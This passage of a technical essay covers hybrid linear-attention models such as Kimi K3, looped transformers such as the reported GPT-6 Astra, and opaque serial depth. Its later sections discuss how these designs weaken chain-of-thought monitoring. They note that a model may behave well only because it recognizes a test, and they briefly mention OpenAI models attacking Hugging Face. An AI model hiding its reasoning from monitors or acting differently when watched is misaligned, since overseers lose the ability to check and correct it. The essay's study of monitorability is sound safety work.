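| Mamba-2 | $S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$ | One decay rate per head |
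| DeltaNet | $S_t=(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$ | Overwriting |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$ | Overwriting and one decay rate per head |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $S_t=(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$ | Overwriting and one decay rate per row |

The designs in the table train much faster than older recurrent networks because their updates are linear in $S$. A program can split a text into chunks, process all the tokens in a chunk at once with large matrix multiplications, and pass only the finished matrix to the next chunk. The total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

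### What a fixed-size memory loses

Each KDA head in K3 has a memory of 128 by 128 numbers, or 16,384. A softmax head of the same dimensions stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token, so its cache reaches 16,384 numbers after 64 tokens. After a million tokens, the cache would be more than 15,000 times as large as the KDA memory.

Something has to give. Suppose the memory holds two entries whose keys stand at an angle $\theta$ to each other. Looking up the first key returns

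$$v_a+\cos\theta\; v_b$$

so part of the second value leaks into the answer unless the keys are perpendicular. In a space of 128 dimensions, at most 128 keys can all be perpendicular to one another. Beyond that number, as SGLang points out, a layer can manage the interference but can't eliminate it.

Copying a long string is the clearest example of a task that requires remembering the whole input. A memory of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ states, so it cannot distinguish more than $2^b$ texts, however it is trained. One KDA head can hold about 524,000 bits at 32 bits per number. That would be enough for roughly 30,000 random tokens from K3's vocabulary of 160,000, and K3 has 6,624 such heads, so the hard limit is high. In practice, interference is the bigger problem because it begins long before the memory reaches that limit.

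*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier proofs of this kind, which show that recurrent networks are weaker than transformers at repeating a sequence, finding an item by its position, and recalling the value paired with a key. Letting a recurrent network write out its reasoning narrows the gap but does not close it.

Zhang and colleagues tested recall on networks with two layers and two heads. One task was to repeat a string of random tokens in reverse, another was to recall the values paired with several keys, and a third was to keep track of 64 stacks as items were added and removed. The strings ranged from 256 to 2,048 tokens. KDA had the highest accuracy on all three tasks as the strings got longer, and it learned the first two much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, which has decay but no delta rule, failed at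 all three in this set-up. Recurrent layers evidently differ a good deal in recall, so the failures of an older design are weak evidence about a newer one.

Nearly all large models of this kind nevertheless keep some softmax layers, which have an entry for every token and can look up an exact name or number from far back in the text. *Kimi Linear* tests how many are needed by comparing several ratios in models with 653 million active parameters. It reports perplexity on held-out text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was lowest, at 5.65, with three KDA layers to each softmax layer. It was 5.66 at one to one, 5.70 at seven to one and 5.82 at fifteen to one. Using softmax attention in every layer gave 5.77, which is worse than the seven-to-one mix.

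These differences are small, and the test used texts of only 4,096 tokens, which rarely require exact recall over long distances. The test supports a three-to-one ratio as a sensible choice for a model of that size, but it doesn't show that 24 softmax layers are enough for K3 at a million tokens.

Ye and colleagues also prove that, on one task, thousands of recurrent layers in a hybrid do not make up for missing softmax layers. The task is a chain of lookups. The prompt lists several tables, the result from one table determines where to look in the next, and the model has to give the final answer without writing down any of the steps. A transformer with three softmax layers can solve the shortest chain that the theorem covers. A hybrid with one softmax layer followed by 4,096 linear-attention layers fails if the text is long enough, as does a transformer with two softmax layers.

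The proof applies only when the text is so long that the number of heads, times the size of each head, times the bits per number, is at most $n^{1/1024}$, where $n$ is the length of the text. For a million tokens that limit is about 1.01, while the product for a layer of K3, at 16 bits per number, is about 200,000. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any text that anyone will ever give to K3, and Ye and colleagues write that its practical implications need checking. It is more useful as a hint to look for weaknesses in tasks that combine several exact lookups in a single pass.

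DeepSeek's approach has a similar limit. In the same paper, Ye and colleagues consider the task of finding whether any earlier number cancels the current one. One layer of full attention can do this with a single small head, but they prove that one layer of compressed, selective attention needs more capacity as its blocks get larger.

### The matched comparison in Kimi Linear

Comparing finished models reveals little about the effect of attention, since the models also differ in size, data and training. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained several versions of one model, each with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Each version used the same training recipe and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. One version used softmax attention throughout, in the compressed form that DeepSeek's earlier models introduced. The others replaced three of every four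 attention layers with Gated DeltaNet or KDA.

| Test | Softmax throughout | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a broad exam | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER, retrieval from long texts | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR, picking out one of several similar passages | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench V2, questions on long documents | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
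| Average of the long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear scored higher than the softmax model on most tests, including some that depend on retrieval, where one would expect a smaller memory to hurt. It also needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. The two models were about equally fast on prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the speed advantage applies mainly to long texts.

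Zhang and colleagues also trained a KDA hybrid whose softmax layers kept the usual rotary position encoding. It averaged 51.8 on the long-context tests, slightly below the model with softmax throughout, so the whole long-context advantage depends on removing the position encoding from the softmax layers. This still counts in KDA's favour, because the softmax layers can do without position information only if another part of the model supplies it. But it doesn't suggest that a fixed memory recalls things better than a cache.

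Moonshot had designed the winning architecture, and 3 billion active parameters is small by 2026 standards. Even so, this comparison is about as fair as any published, and its result probably explains why the company was willing to risk using the design in a far larger model.

### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

K3 uses the same three-to-one pattern on a much larger scale. Its model card lists 69 KDA layers, 24 softmax layers and 104 billion active parameters. The pattern repeats 23 times, followed by one extra softmax layer.

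According to SGLang, the cache takes about 27 KB per token, or 27 GB for a million tokens, compared with 105 GB if all 93 layers used K3's form of softmax attention. The KDA memories add 54 MB per conversation on each of eight processors, regardless of the conversation's length. Each processor handles 12 of the 96 heads in each of 69 layers, and each head stores 16,384 four-byte numbers, which gives the 54 MB.

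DeepSeek V4-Pro needs only about 5 GB at the same length. K3's 24 softmax layers alone use five times as much memory as all 61 of V4's layers, because they keep an entry for every token. So replacing attention with recurrent layers is not obviously the best way to save memory, at least while the remaining layers keep a full cache. Chen and colleagues report that Jianlin Su, a prominent Moonshot researcher, gave two reasons for not changing those layers. The company had not found a better design, and it didn't want to change too many things at once. Chen and colleagues expect a future Kimi model to replace the softmax layers. A company could use KDA in most layers and V4's compression in the rest.

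In service, the storage needed for KDA's fixed-size memory also grows with the length of the text. Many requests to an AI agent begin with the same long text, and a server saves work by keeping the results for that shared opening. It can cut off a normal cache at any token, but it can't return a KDA memory to an earlier point, because each token overwrites it. The server therefore has to save copies as it processes the text. The vLLM project's software saves one every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. For a million tokens, the copies take up about 1.7 GB per processor, which is far less than the softmax cache but about 30 times the advertised 54 MB.

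### Attention Residuals

K3's other main change affects the residual stream. By layer 90 of a standard transformer, whatever layer 3 added to the stream is mixed with dozens of later contributions. DeepSeek addressed this by widening the stream to four vectors. In K3, Moonshot instead lets each layer draw selectively on earlier sums of layer outputs.

K3 divides its 93 layers into eight groups, seven with 12 layers and the last with nine. Within a group, outputs add up as usual. When the group ends, the model saves the sum and starts again from zero. The input to layer $\ell$ is then a weighted average

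$$h_\ell=\sum_i \alpha_{\ell,i}\,b_i,\qquad \alpha_{\ell}=\text{softmax}(w_\ell\cdot b_0,\;w_\ell\cdot b_1,\ldots)$$

where $b_0$ is the embedding, the other $b_i$ are the saved sums plus the unfinished sum of the current group, and $w_\ell$ is a vector that layer $\ell$ learned in training. Layer 50, for example, is the second layer of the fifth group. It draws on the embedding, four finished sums and the output of layer 49. This is attention over layers instead of over tokens, and the weights differ from token to token because the sums do.

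Chen and colleagues write that the method makes training 1.25 times as efficient as ordinary residual connections. According to SGLang, it slows typical use by less than 2%.

Blending whole vectors should leave the meaning of each direction unchanged, as with DeepSeek's parallel streams. A steering vector added in the second group would stay in that group's sum, but how much of it reached layer 90 would depend on a weight that changes with every token. The logit lens is harder to apply because it converts a running total into a prediction, and K3 has no single running total partway through the model. Researchers could add the saved sums together, but no layer of K3 takes that unweighted total as its input.

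*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the ordinary stream and adds attention over layers to it. In the original method, the largest weight in deep layers was only about 0.2, so those layers drew a little on every earlier layer. The variant selects among the changes that layers make rather than among accumulated totals, and its largest weights were around 0.6. In a model with 7.6 billion parameters, it improved on the ordinary residual connection by 8.2% and ran faster than Moonshot's method. K3 is far larger, but the result suggests that a model can get most of the benefit while keeping a single stream.

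### How much of K3's improvement comes from its architecture

*Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, claims about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of the previous model, Kimi K2, which means roughly that K2's methods would need 2.5 times as much computation to reach the same quality. The launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) attributes the gain to the combination of the new layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and "refined training and data recipes".

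The earlier experiments allow a rough division of K3's improvement among its causes. Zhang and colleagues found that the KDA hybrid reduced computation by a factor of about 1.16 compared with using softmax attention in every layer, in models with up to 1.7 billion active parameters. Attention Residuals reduced it by a factor of 1.25. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 1.45, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for the experts, the optimizer and the data. K3 has around 60 times as many active parameters as the largest model in the KDA test, so the real division could be quite different. Still, KDA and Attention Residuals, the two departures from the standard transformer, probably produced less than half of the improvement.

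K3 was close to the best closed models of July 2026 but behind them overall. Kimi conceded in its announcement that K3 "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools, compared with 53.3 for Fable 5 and 44.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On CritPt, which tests research-level physics, K3 scored 23.4, compared with 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 led on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, with 42 to Fable 5's 35 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 39. The newsletter arxiviq reports in *Kimi K3* that independent testers ranked the model fourth on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability and first on WebDev Arena, where people vote on websites built by models.

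If the recurrent layers were a serious handicap, K3 should do worse on long texts. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, it scored 74.7, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.7 and Fable 5 at 70.0. Its weakest results are in hard science, and there is no particular reason to blame the attention layers for those. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can tell whether the remaining gap is related to architecture.

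### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax tried a hybrid earlier and gave it up. Its Text-01 and M1 models, released in the first half of 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. The company went back to softmax attention in every layer for M2, released that October, and kept it in later M2 updates.

MiniMax's engineers said their hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. They discovered only at larger scale that it was clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning over a text. They also found the supporting software immature. It was difficult to reuse results across prompts with the same opening or to store the memory at low precision, so the theoretical savings of linear attention were hard to get in practice.

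The software complaint is now much weaker. Moonshot contributed code to vLLM for reusing KDA memories, SGLang's developers wrote their own, and both systems could run K3 from the day its weights came out. The complaint about reasoning is harder to dismiss, partly because the reasoning involved resembles the chain of lookups in the proof by Ye and colleagues. Ordinary benchmarks had also missed the problem, so K3 could have a similar weakness that nobody has measured.

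But MiniMax's design was also weaker than Moonshot's. Its linear attention had no delta rule, and it had half the proportion of softmax layers, with one for every seven linear layers. In the Kimi Linear experiments, each of these choices made results worse. MiniMax's experience is good evidence that a hybrid can look fine in tests and still fall short. It is much weaker evidence against hybrids in general now that several other companies have released large ones.

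Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. According to Raschka's *Hybrid Attention*, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2 as their more efficient layer. Ling 2.5, with about a trillion parameters, still uses Lightning Attention, which MiniMax abandoned. Its developers report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens, though Raschka cautions that this compares two complete systems and does not isolate the effect of the attention mechanism. AliceAI-Foundation-80B, from November 2026, adopted Moonshot's KDA at the same three-to-one ratio.

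### Converting a trained transformer

A company can convert a trained transformer into a hybrid instead of training one from scratch. Linear-attention layers use queries, keys and values, as softmax layers do, so engineers can copy the matrices that produce them from the trained softmax layers into the new ones. They can then train the hybrid to imitate the original model's outputs, which takes far less text than the original training did.

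*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) belongs to the same line of work as *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), in which Junxiong Wang, Daniele Paliotta and colleagues converted Llama models into hybrids with Mamba layers. Their colleagues included Tri Dao, one of Mamba's inventors, and Alexander Rush, one of the two parties to the 2027 wager on transformers. Hybrids that kept a quarter of the softmax layers did about as well as the originals on chat benchmarks. *Delta Attention Residuals* extends this idea of modifying existing models to the residual stream. Its variant can be added by fine-tuning without disrupting what the model has learned.

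Conversion makes recurrent layers less risky to try, because a company can add them to a model it already has, keep as many softmax layers as it finds necessary in testing, and return to the original if the results are poor. It also means that the money already spent on training transformers is no longer a reason to expect the architecture to last. Interpretability researchers get a convenient experiment, since they can apply the same probe to a model before and after conversion. However, a hybrid trained to imitate a transformer may resemble it more closely inside than one trained from scratch, so tools that still work after a conversion might fail on K3.

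### Hybrids on the strict and broad readings

K3 and Qwen3.5 use softmax attention in only about a quarter of their layers, so they no longer count as transformers under the strict definition, though they still do under the broad one.

Attention Residuals fit the broad reading less well than KDA does, because K3 has a residual stream only if that term covers a set of partial sums that each layer mixes in its own proportions. This use of the term seems reasonable because all the layers still write to and read from the same vector space, but someone could fairly disagree.

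For the tools, the loss in the KDA layers is real but smaller than it may look. The memory has no slot for each token, so a researcher cannot simply look up how much "park" drew on "dogs". The update rule is linear in $S$, however, and writing it out over the whole text gives

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}\left(q_t^{\top}P_{t,s}\,\beta_s k_s\right)v_s$$

where $P_{t,s}$ is the product of all the decays and overwrites between token $s$ and token $t$. The expression in brackets is a single number for each earlier token, much like an attention weight. Unlike softmax weights, these numbers can be negative and don't add up to one, so they are harder to interpret, but a researcher can compute them exactly.

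Recurrence of this kind also does little to reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. Each KDA layer's memory passes only to the same layer at the next token, so a late layer's result still reaches the early layers only through the text. Within a layer, the memory can carry information forward without putting it into words, including a running record such as the contents of a stack.

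## GPT-6 Astra and repeated passes through the same layers

DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 changed how tokens exchange information, but they still run each token through the stack of layers once. A looped transformer runs each token through some or all of its layers several times before producing the next token, a technique called recurrent depth. The technique had been a minor research topic for years when the technology publication The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was using it in GPT-6 Astra. The report alarmed several safety researchers, because extra passes let a model do more reasoning that it never writes down.

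### What a second pass saves

OpenAI doesn't publish its designs, so a small open model is a better place to see how looping works. Nanbeige 4.2, released in July 2026, has 3 billion parameters and 22 transformer blocks. Each token's vector goes through all 22, and the model then feeds the result back into block 1 and runs the whole stack again. If $F$ stands for the stack and $h_0$ for the embedding, an ordinary model computes $F(h_0)$, while Nanbeige computes

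$$h=F(F(h_0))$$

By then the vector has gone through 44 blocks, although the model stores weights for only 22. Raschka estimates that about a quarter of the model's 3 billion parameters are in the embedding and output layers, which do not repeat. That leaves roughly 2.25 billion for the blocks. A conventional model with 44 separate blocks would need twice as many block parameters, for a total of 5.25 billion. At two bytes per weight, reusing the blocks saves about 4.5 GB.

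Reusing layers does not save computation. Running 22 blocks twice takes as much computation as running 44 different blocks once, and in training, backpropagation has to go through both passes.

The KV cache doesn't shrink either. Block 1 receives a different vector on the second pass than on the first, so it produces different keys and values, and the model has to store both sets. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the passes. This halved the cache but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches. They also considered more passes, but these helped only a little and made training slower and less stable.

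### Recurrence over depth and recurrence over tokens

K3's memory layers are also recurrent, but they carry information from one token to the next. A looped transformer repeats its layers on the same token and still uses attention to move information between tokens.

The direction determines how long a chain of unwritten computation can be. With $L$ blocks and $k$ passes, the chain is $kL$ blocks long, however much text the model has processed. Some proposed designs, such as the one in Yifan Zhang's *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), instead feed the last layer's vector for one token into the computation for the next, so the chain is $tL$ blocks long after $t$ tokens. For a stack of 44 blocks and 1,000 tokens, that is 44,000 blocks, compared with 44 in Nanbeige.

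*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) describes a version partway between the two. Each loop restarts from the token's embedding and gets the previous loop's results only through the keys and values stored for earlier tokens.

Looping weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that hard reasoning has to pass through text, in proportion to the number of passes. In Nanbeige, the output of block 22 goes straight back into block 1, but the model can still take only a limited number of steps before it writes something. A 22-block model that loops twice has the same limit as an ordinary 44-block model. The argument would fail altogether only if the number of passes had no practical ceiling.

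### From Universal Transformers to Loopie

The Universal Transformer of 2018 repeated a single block, and the number of passes could vary by position. After each pass, a small learned function gave every position a probability of stopping. The model stopped updating a position once its probabilities added up to more than a threshold, so one position might get two passes and another four.

Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses a router for the same purpose, much as a mixture-of-experts model uses one to choose experts. In the paper's tests, an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. At larger sizes, the looped version caught up and often did better, especially when the training budget was small.

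Huginn, also from 2025, took looping much further. It has 3.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 800 billion tokens. Two opening blocks convert the text into a vector $e$, four shared blocks repeat, and two closing blocks prepare the prediction. The repeated part starts from random numbers $s_0$, and each loop computes

$$s_r=R(e,s_{r-1})$$

where $R$ is a learned projection followed by the four shared blocks. Each loop takes in $e$ again, so the input doesn't fade as the loops go on. During training the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, which prepared the model to run with more or fewer later. Its developers ran it with as many as 64, at which point a token goes through $2+4\times 64+2=260$ blocks.

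How much the extra loops helped depended on the task. Huginn's scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores on school mathematics and programming problems kept rising for longer. Raschka describes another 2025 experiment that fits this pattern. With the number of parameters fixed, looping hardly changed how much a model could memorize but improved its answers to multi-step mathematics problems. Loops seem to help a model work something out, while extra parameters also let it store more facts.

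ByteDance's Ouro, from later in 2025, uses far fewer loops. The 2.6-billion-parameter version runs 48 blocks four times. Its developers report better results than standard transformers of similar size trained on the same data, but this comparison favors Ouro because four passes take about four times the computation of one. A learned gate chooses which pass supplies the answer, although the released code always runs all four.

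Loopie, a model from July 2026, has 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token, and makes two passes through the same layers. Earlier work had found that, for the same amount of computation, multiplying a model's parameters helped more than multiplying its passes by the same number. Loopie's developers say their model overcomes that result. Part of the advantage reportedly comes from reusing weights, which reduces the time the processor spends fetching them from memory.

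The fairest comparison of looped and ordinary models so far is SMELT, from September 2026. SMELT ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's blocks twice, made the vectors narrower to offset the extra computation, added experts to restore the parameter count, and adjusted the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size. The models had up to 54 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Fitted curves indicated that the looped version needed about 7% to 18% less training computation to reach the same loss. That saving is worthwhile for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but it is smaller than the gain Moonshot reported for Attention Residuals.

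### Why larger models make fewer passes

Between Huginn and Loopie, the number of passes fell from 32 to four and then two. Part of this fall is only apparent, because Huginn repeats four blocks per pass and Ouro repeats 48. A token goes through 132 blocks in Huginn with 32 passes and 192 in Ouro with four. In Nanbeige it goes through 44, which is a real reduction.

The main reason is probably that an extra pass through the same blocks takes as much computation as a pass through new ones, which could also store more facts. Looping is therefore most attractive when memory for weights is scarce, as on a phone. A large mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, can add parameters without much extra computation, so it benefits less from saving them.

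Stability also limits the number of loops. An ordinary looped transformer with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and broke down at nine, while a stabilized version could train with up to twelve. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes one way this happens, called "latent overthinking", in which a later loop overwrites a correct intermediate result with a worse one. Liu's remedy is a residual connection that keeps a running summary of earlier loops and learns how much of each new update to apply. With this change, a model with 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps.

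Sudoku is very different from language modeling because a solver can check a partial solution against fixed rules at each step, and ordinary text offers no comparable check. Still, the result suggests that the limit on the number of useful loops depends on the design and could rise.

Other recent work makes looping more efficient. Bai's *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* reports that a looped design beat OLMo 3, an open conventional model, at three sizes up to 3 billion parameters, and that the smallest versions of the two took almost exactly the same time to run. Ruixiang Zhang's *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes a way to choose the next token using the difference between a model's final prediction and the one it would have made after an earlier pass. This raised Ouro's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 61.9% to 73.3% without further training,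 and let looped models match their usual performance with half the loops.

Adding loops to a finished model has given mixed results. Simply running a trained transformer's blocks twice usually makes it worse. Nanbeige's developers got better results by training the looped design from scratch than by converting an existing model. But Bai added loops to a small Qwen model and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, and it learned about 1.4 times as efficiently as the same model without loops.

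Two passes therefore look like the efficient choice for now. Nobody has published a test of many passes in a model near Astra's size, so it is hard to say whether a company with enough computation would want them.

### Measuring how much a model can do without writing

Counting layers is a crude way to compare models when layers repeat or do different amounts of work. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind propose a more exact measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without an intermediate step that people can interpret, such as written text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has turned the idea into a standard that a company could apply to its own models.

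The measure counts only steps that have to happen one after another. Redwood imagines a circuit in which each gate combines two 32-bit numbers into one. Adding eight numbers on such a circuit takes seven additions but only three rounds, because four pairs can go first, then two, then one. In general, adding $d$ numbers takes $\log_2 d$ rounds, rounded up. Transformer layers consist largely of such sums, some over the entries of a vector and some over the tokens in the context. For a transformer with full attention, Redwood gives the approximation

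$$D\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the hidden size (the number of entries in the residual stream), $n$ is the length of the context in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of one million tokens. The logarithm of 8,192 is 13, and that of a million is just under 20. Each layer then contributes $4\times 13+20+17=89$ steps, and the total is

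$$60\times 89=5{,}340$$

With two passes through all 60 layers, the depth doubles to 10,680.

Doubling the hidden size adds only four steps per layer, and doubling the context adds one. The depth therefore depends almost entirely on how many layers a token goes through, which explains why it has barely grown as models have become larger. By the same formula, GPT-3, with 96 blocks, a hidden size of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, has a depth of about 8,060. That is more than the depth of the single-pass model in the example, although that model could be much larger and reads texts almost 500 times as long. Instead of increasing the depth, developers have made models reason for longer by having them write out more of their reasoning.

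According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprising if any closed model had more than twice that. The example model would have a depth of 16,020 with three passes and would exceed 17,000 with four. So a company could loop a fairly shallow model two or three times and stay within the range of existing models. Redwood makes the same point by noting that a 120-layer model has about the same depth as a 60-layer model run twice. It adds that without looping, even doubling the depth would take years at the rate ordinary models have been getting deeper.

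At 89 steps per layer, an ordinary transformer would need about 190 layers to reach 17,000 steps. Newer designs can have more depth in each layer. Redwood singles out two of them, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It considers K3's extra depth a mild concern, but attributes V4-Pro's to a flaw in the definition of depth, which counts long chains of trivial arithmetic as useful reasoning. K3 carries its memory through the whole text, but its total depth is still moderate because software can calculate the memory updates in parallel, which adds only modest depth.

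The measure also counts a chain of thought as readable text even when training has made it garbled, so a model could become much harder to monitor without any change in its depth. Redwood accepted this because it wanted a number that a company can calculate before training starts. The number is an upper limit on how many steps a model can take silently, and it doesn't measure how well the model uses them. Looped layers also share weights, so 60 layers run twice can probably do less than 120 different ones.

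### The Astra episode

Around September 1, 2026, about two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Information cited inside information that the model used recurrent depth. Within hours, Marcus (2026) responded in *Red Alert* that OpenAI was about to cross a safety "redline". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few redlines (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Fortune).

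Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but said the causes did not depend on changes in architecture.

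His position was a little awkward because he, Korbak and others had used a 2025 paper to ask developers to test how well people can monitor their models and to report the results, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Under the European Union's code of practice, AI companies file these results with the EU's AI Office.

On September 3, OpenAI published Astra's system card, its report on the model's safety tests, and began giving a limited group of organizations access to the model. The release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes Astra as the company's most aligned model. One test measured whether models would go beyond their authorized target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

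The results on monitoring were worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly 30 pages on the subject. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card reports that chain-of-thought monitoring is substantially less effective for Astra than for Sol, and that Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning and has much more control over what it writes. Raschka describes the decline as slight and links it mostly to shorter, less informative chains of thought.

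These results make the improvement in behaviour harder to trust. A model that stays within its limits in every test may have good aims, or it may have recognized that it was being tested. Its written reasoning is one of the few ways to distinguish these explanations, so a decline in that reasoning matters even when the test scores improve.

Three days after the system card, Pachocki returned to the subject in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which he wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". (CoT is short for chain of thought.)

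OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed the design since. Pachocki's statement fits a looped model, but as Raschka points out, it would fit equally well if Astra had twice as many ordinary blocks as GPT-4. The closest to a confirmation is Kahn's paraphrase of Pachocki and several colleagues, who criticized the original report and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. On December 5, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

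Raschka thinks the report is very likely right, and OpenAI has published nothing that suggests otherwise. If the report is right, one of the leading models of 2026 was no longer a transformer on the strict reading, though it probably still was on the broad one.

### How alarming is a second pass?

Raschka makes the clearest case for not worrying about looped models. A looped model does more computation between written tokens, but so does a larger model, and nobody objected to that when OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 in several sizes. Luna, a smaller version, uses about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to reach similar scores, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so their chains of thought get shorter. OpenAI also hid most of its models' reasoning from users long before Astra, so any loss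 of written reasoning mainly affects the company's own monitoring.

This is a convincing defence of looping in particular. A 32-layer model that runs twice has no more room for silent reasoning than a 64-layer model that runs once, and the shared weights may even make it slightly easier to study. But the comparison with Sol and Luna is not very comforting, because if larger models can also do more without writing out their reasoning, monitoring gets weaker with every generation and looping adds to an existing problem.

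Many of the alarmed researchers would accept the point about Astra. Several told Kahn, or wrote publicly, that they were less worried about that model than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, raised the future use of such architectures in reply to Pachocki. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the reported design "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

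Looping differs from ordinary depth in one way that supports this worry. A developer who wants a deeper conventional model has to train one, which takes longer and costs more. A developer with a looped model can train it mostly at a low number of passes and raise the number later, as Huginn's developers did when they went from an average of 32 to 64. A promise to stay within a factor of two of GPT-4 is therefore easier to abandon with a looped model than with an ordinary transformer. But most of the looped models tested so far gained little from extra passes, and each pass adds to the compute needed for every token.

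It is also unclear whether looping caused Astra's decline in monitorability. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares Astra with Sol on questions that require finding several facts in sequence, such as a person, then that person's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. When neither model wrote out intermediate steps, Sol did badly on all the examples selected for the comparison, while Astra did well on some, moderately well on others and badly on the rest.

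More passes would help with this kind of question because the model can use each fact to look up the next. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. But Astra presumably also differs from Sol in its training and data, and Raschka attributes most of its success to those. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing Astra's opaque serial depth, or its scores on such questions with different numbers of passes.

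### OpenAI's study of reasoning without written steps

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues. They looked at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models. Monitorability is hard to measure directly, so they used two proxies: how well a model solves problems when it can't write out its reasoning, and how well it can control the content of its chain of thought.

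Some architectural changes improved reasoning without written steps. So did lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after it has learned to predict text but before any further training. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

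This supports Pachocki's claim in September that monitoring would weaken for reasons unrelated to architecture, since almost everything that improves a language model also lowers its perplexity. But architecture also has an effect of its own. According to Draganover, models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without writing their reasoning down, and changes such as looping can increase that ability further.

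The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view of the trend from outside the companies. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), it reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening in its pre-release tests of models.

A ban on looping would therefore slow the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring but not stop it. An unlooped transformer as deep as Astra and trained equally well might be nearly as hard to monitor. The number of passes is worth watching most of all because it could rise much faster than perplexity can fall. Going from two passes to 20 would increase the example model's serial steps from 10,680 to 106,800, about six times the highest figure for any open model that reasons in text.

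## Models that would reason in vectors instead of text

A looped model runs a fixed number of steps without producing text, and then has to write something. Latent reasoning, often called neuralese, would remove that limit by passing the model's vectors from one step to the next, so a chain of unwritten computation could continue through an entire answer. No company has said that any of its leading models works this way, but researchers have built small models that do.

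### How much a token carries

At each step a language model reduces its final vector to one token from its vocabulary. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, used a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so each token could carry at most

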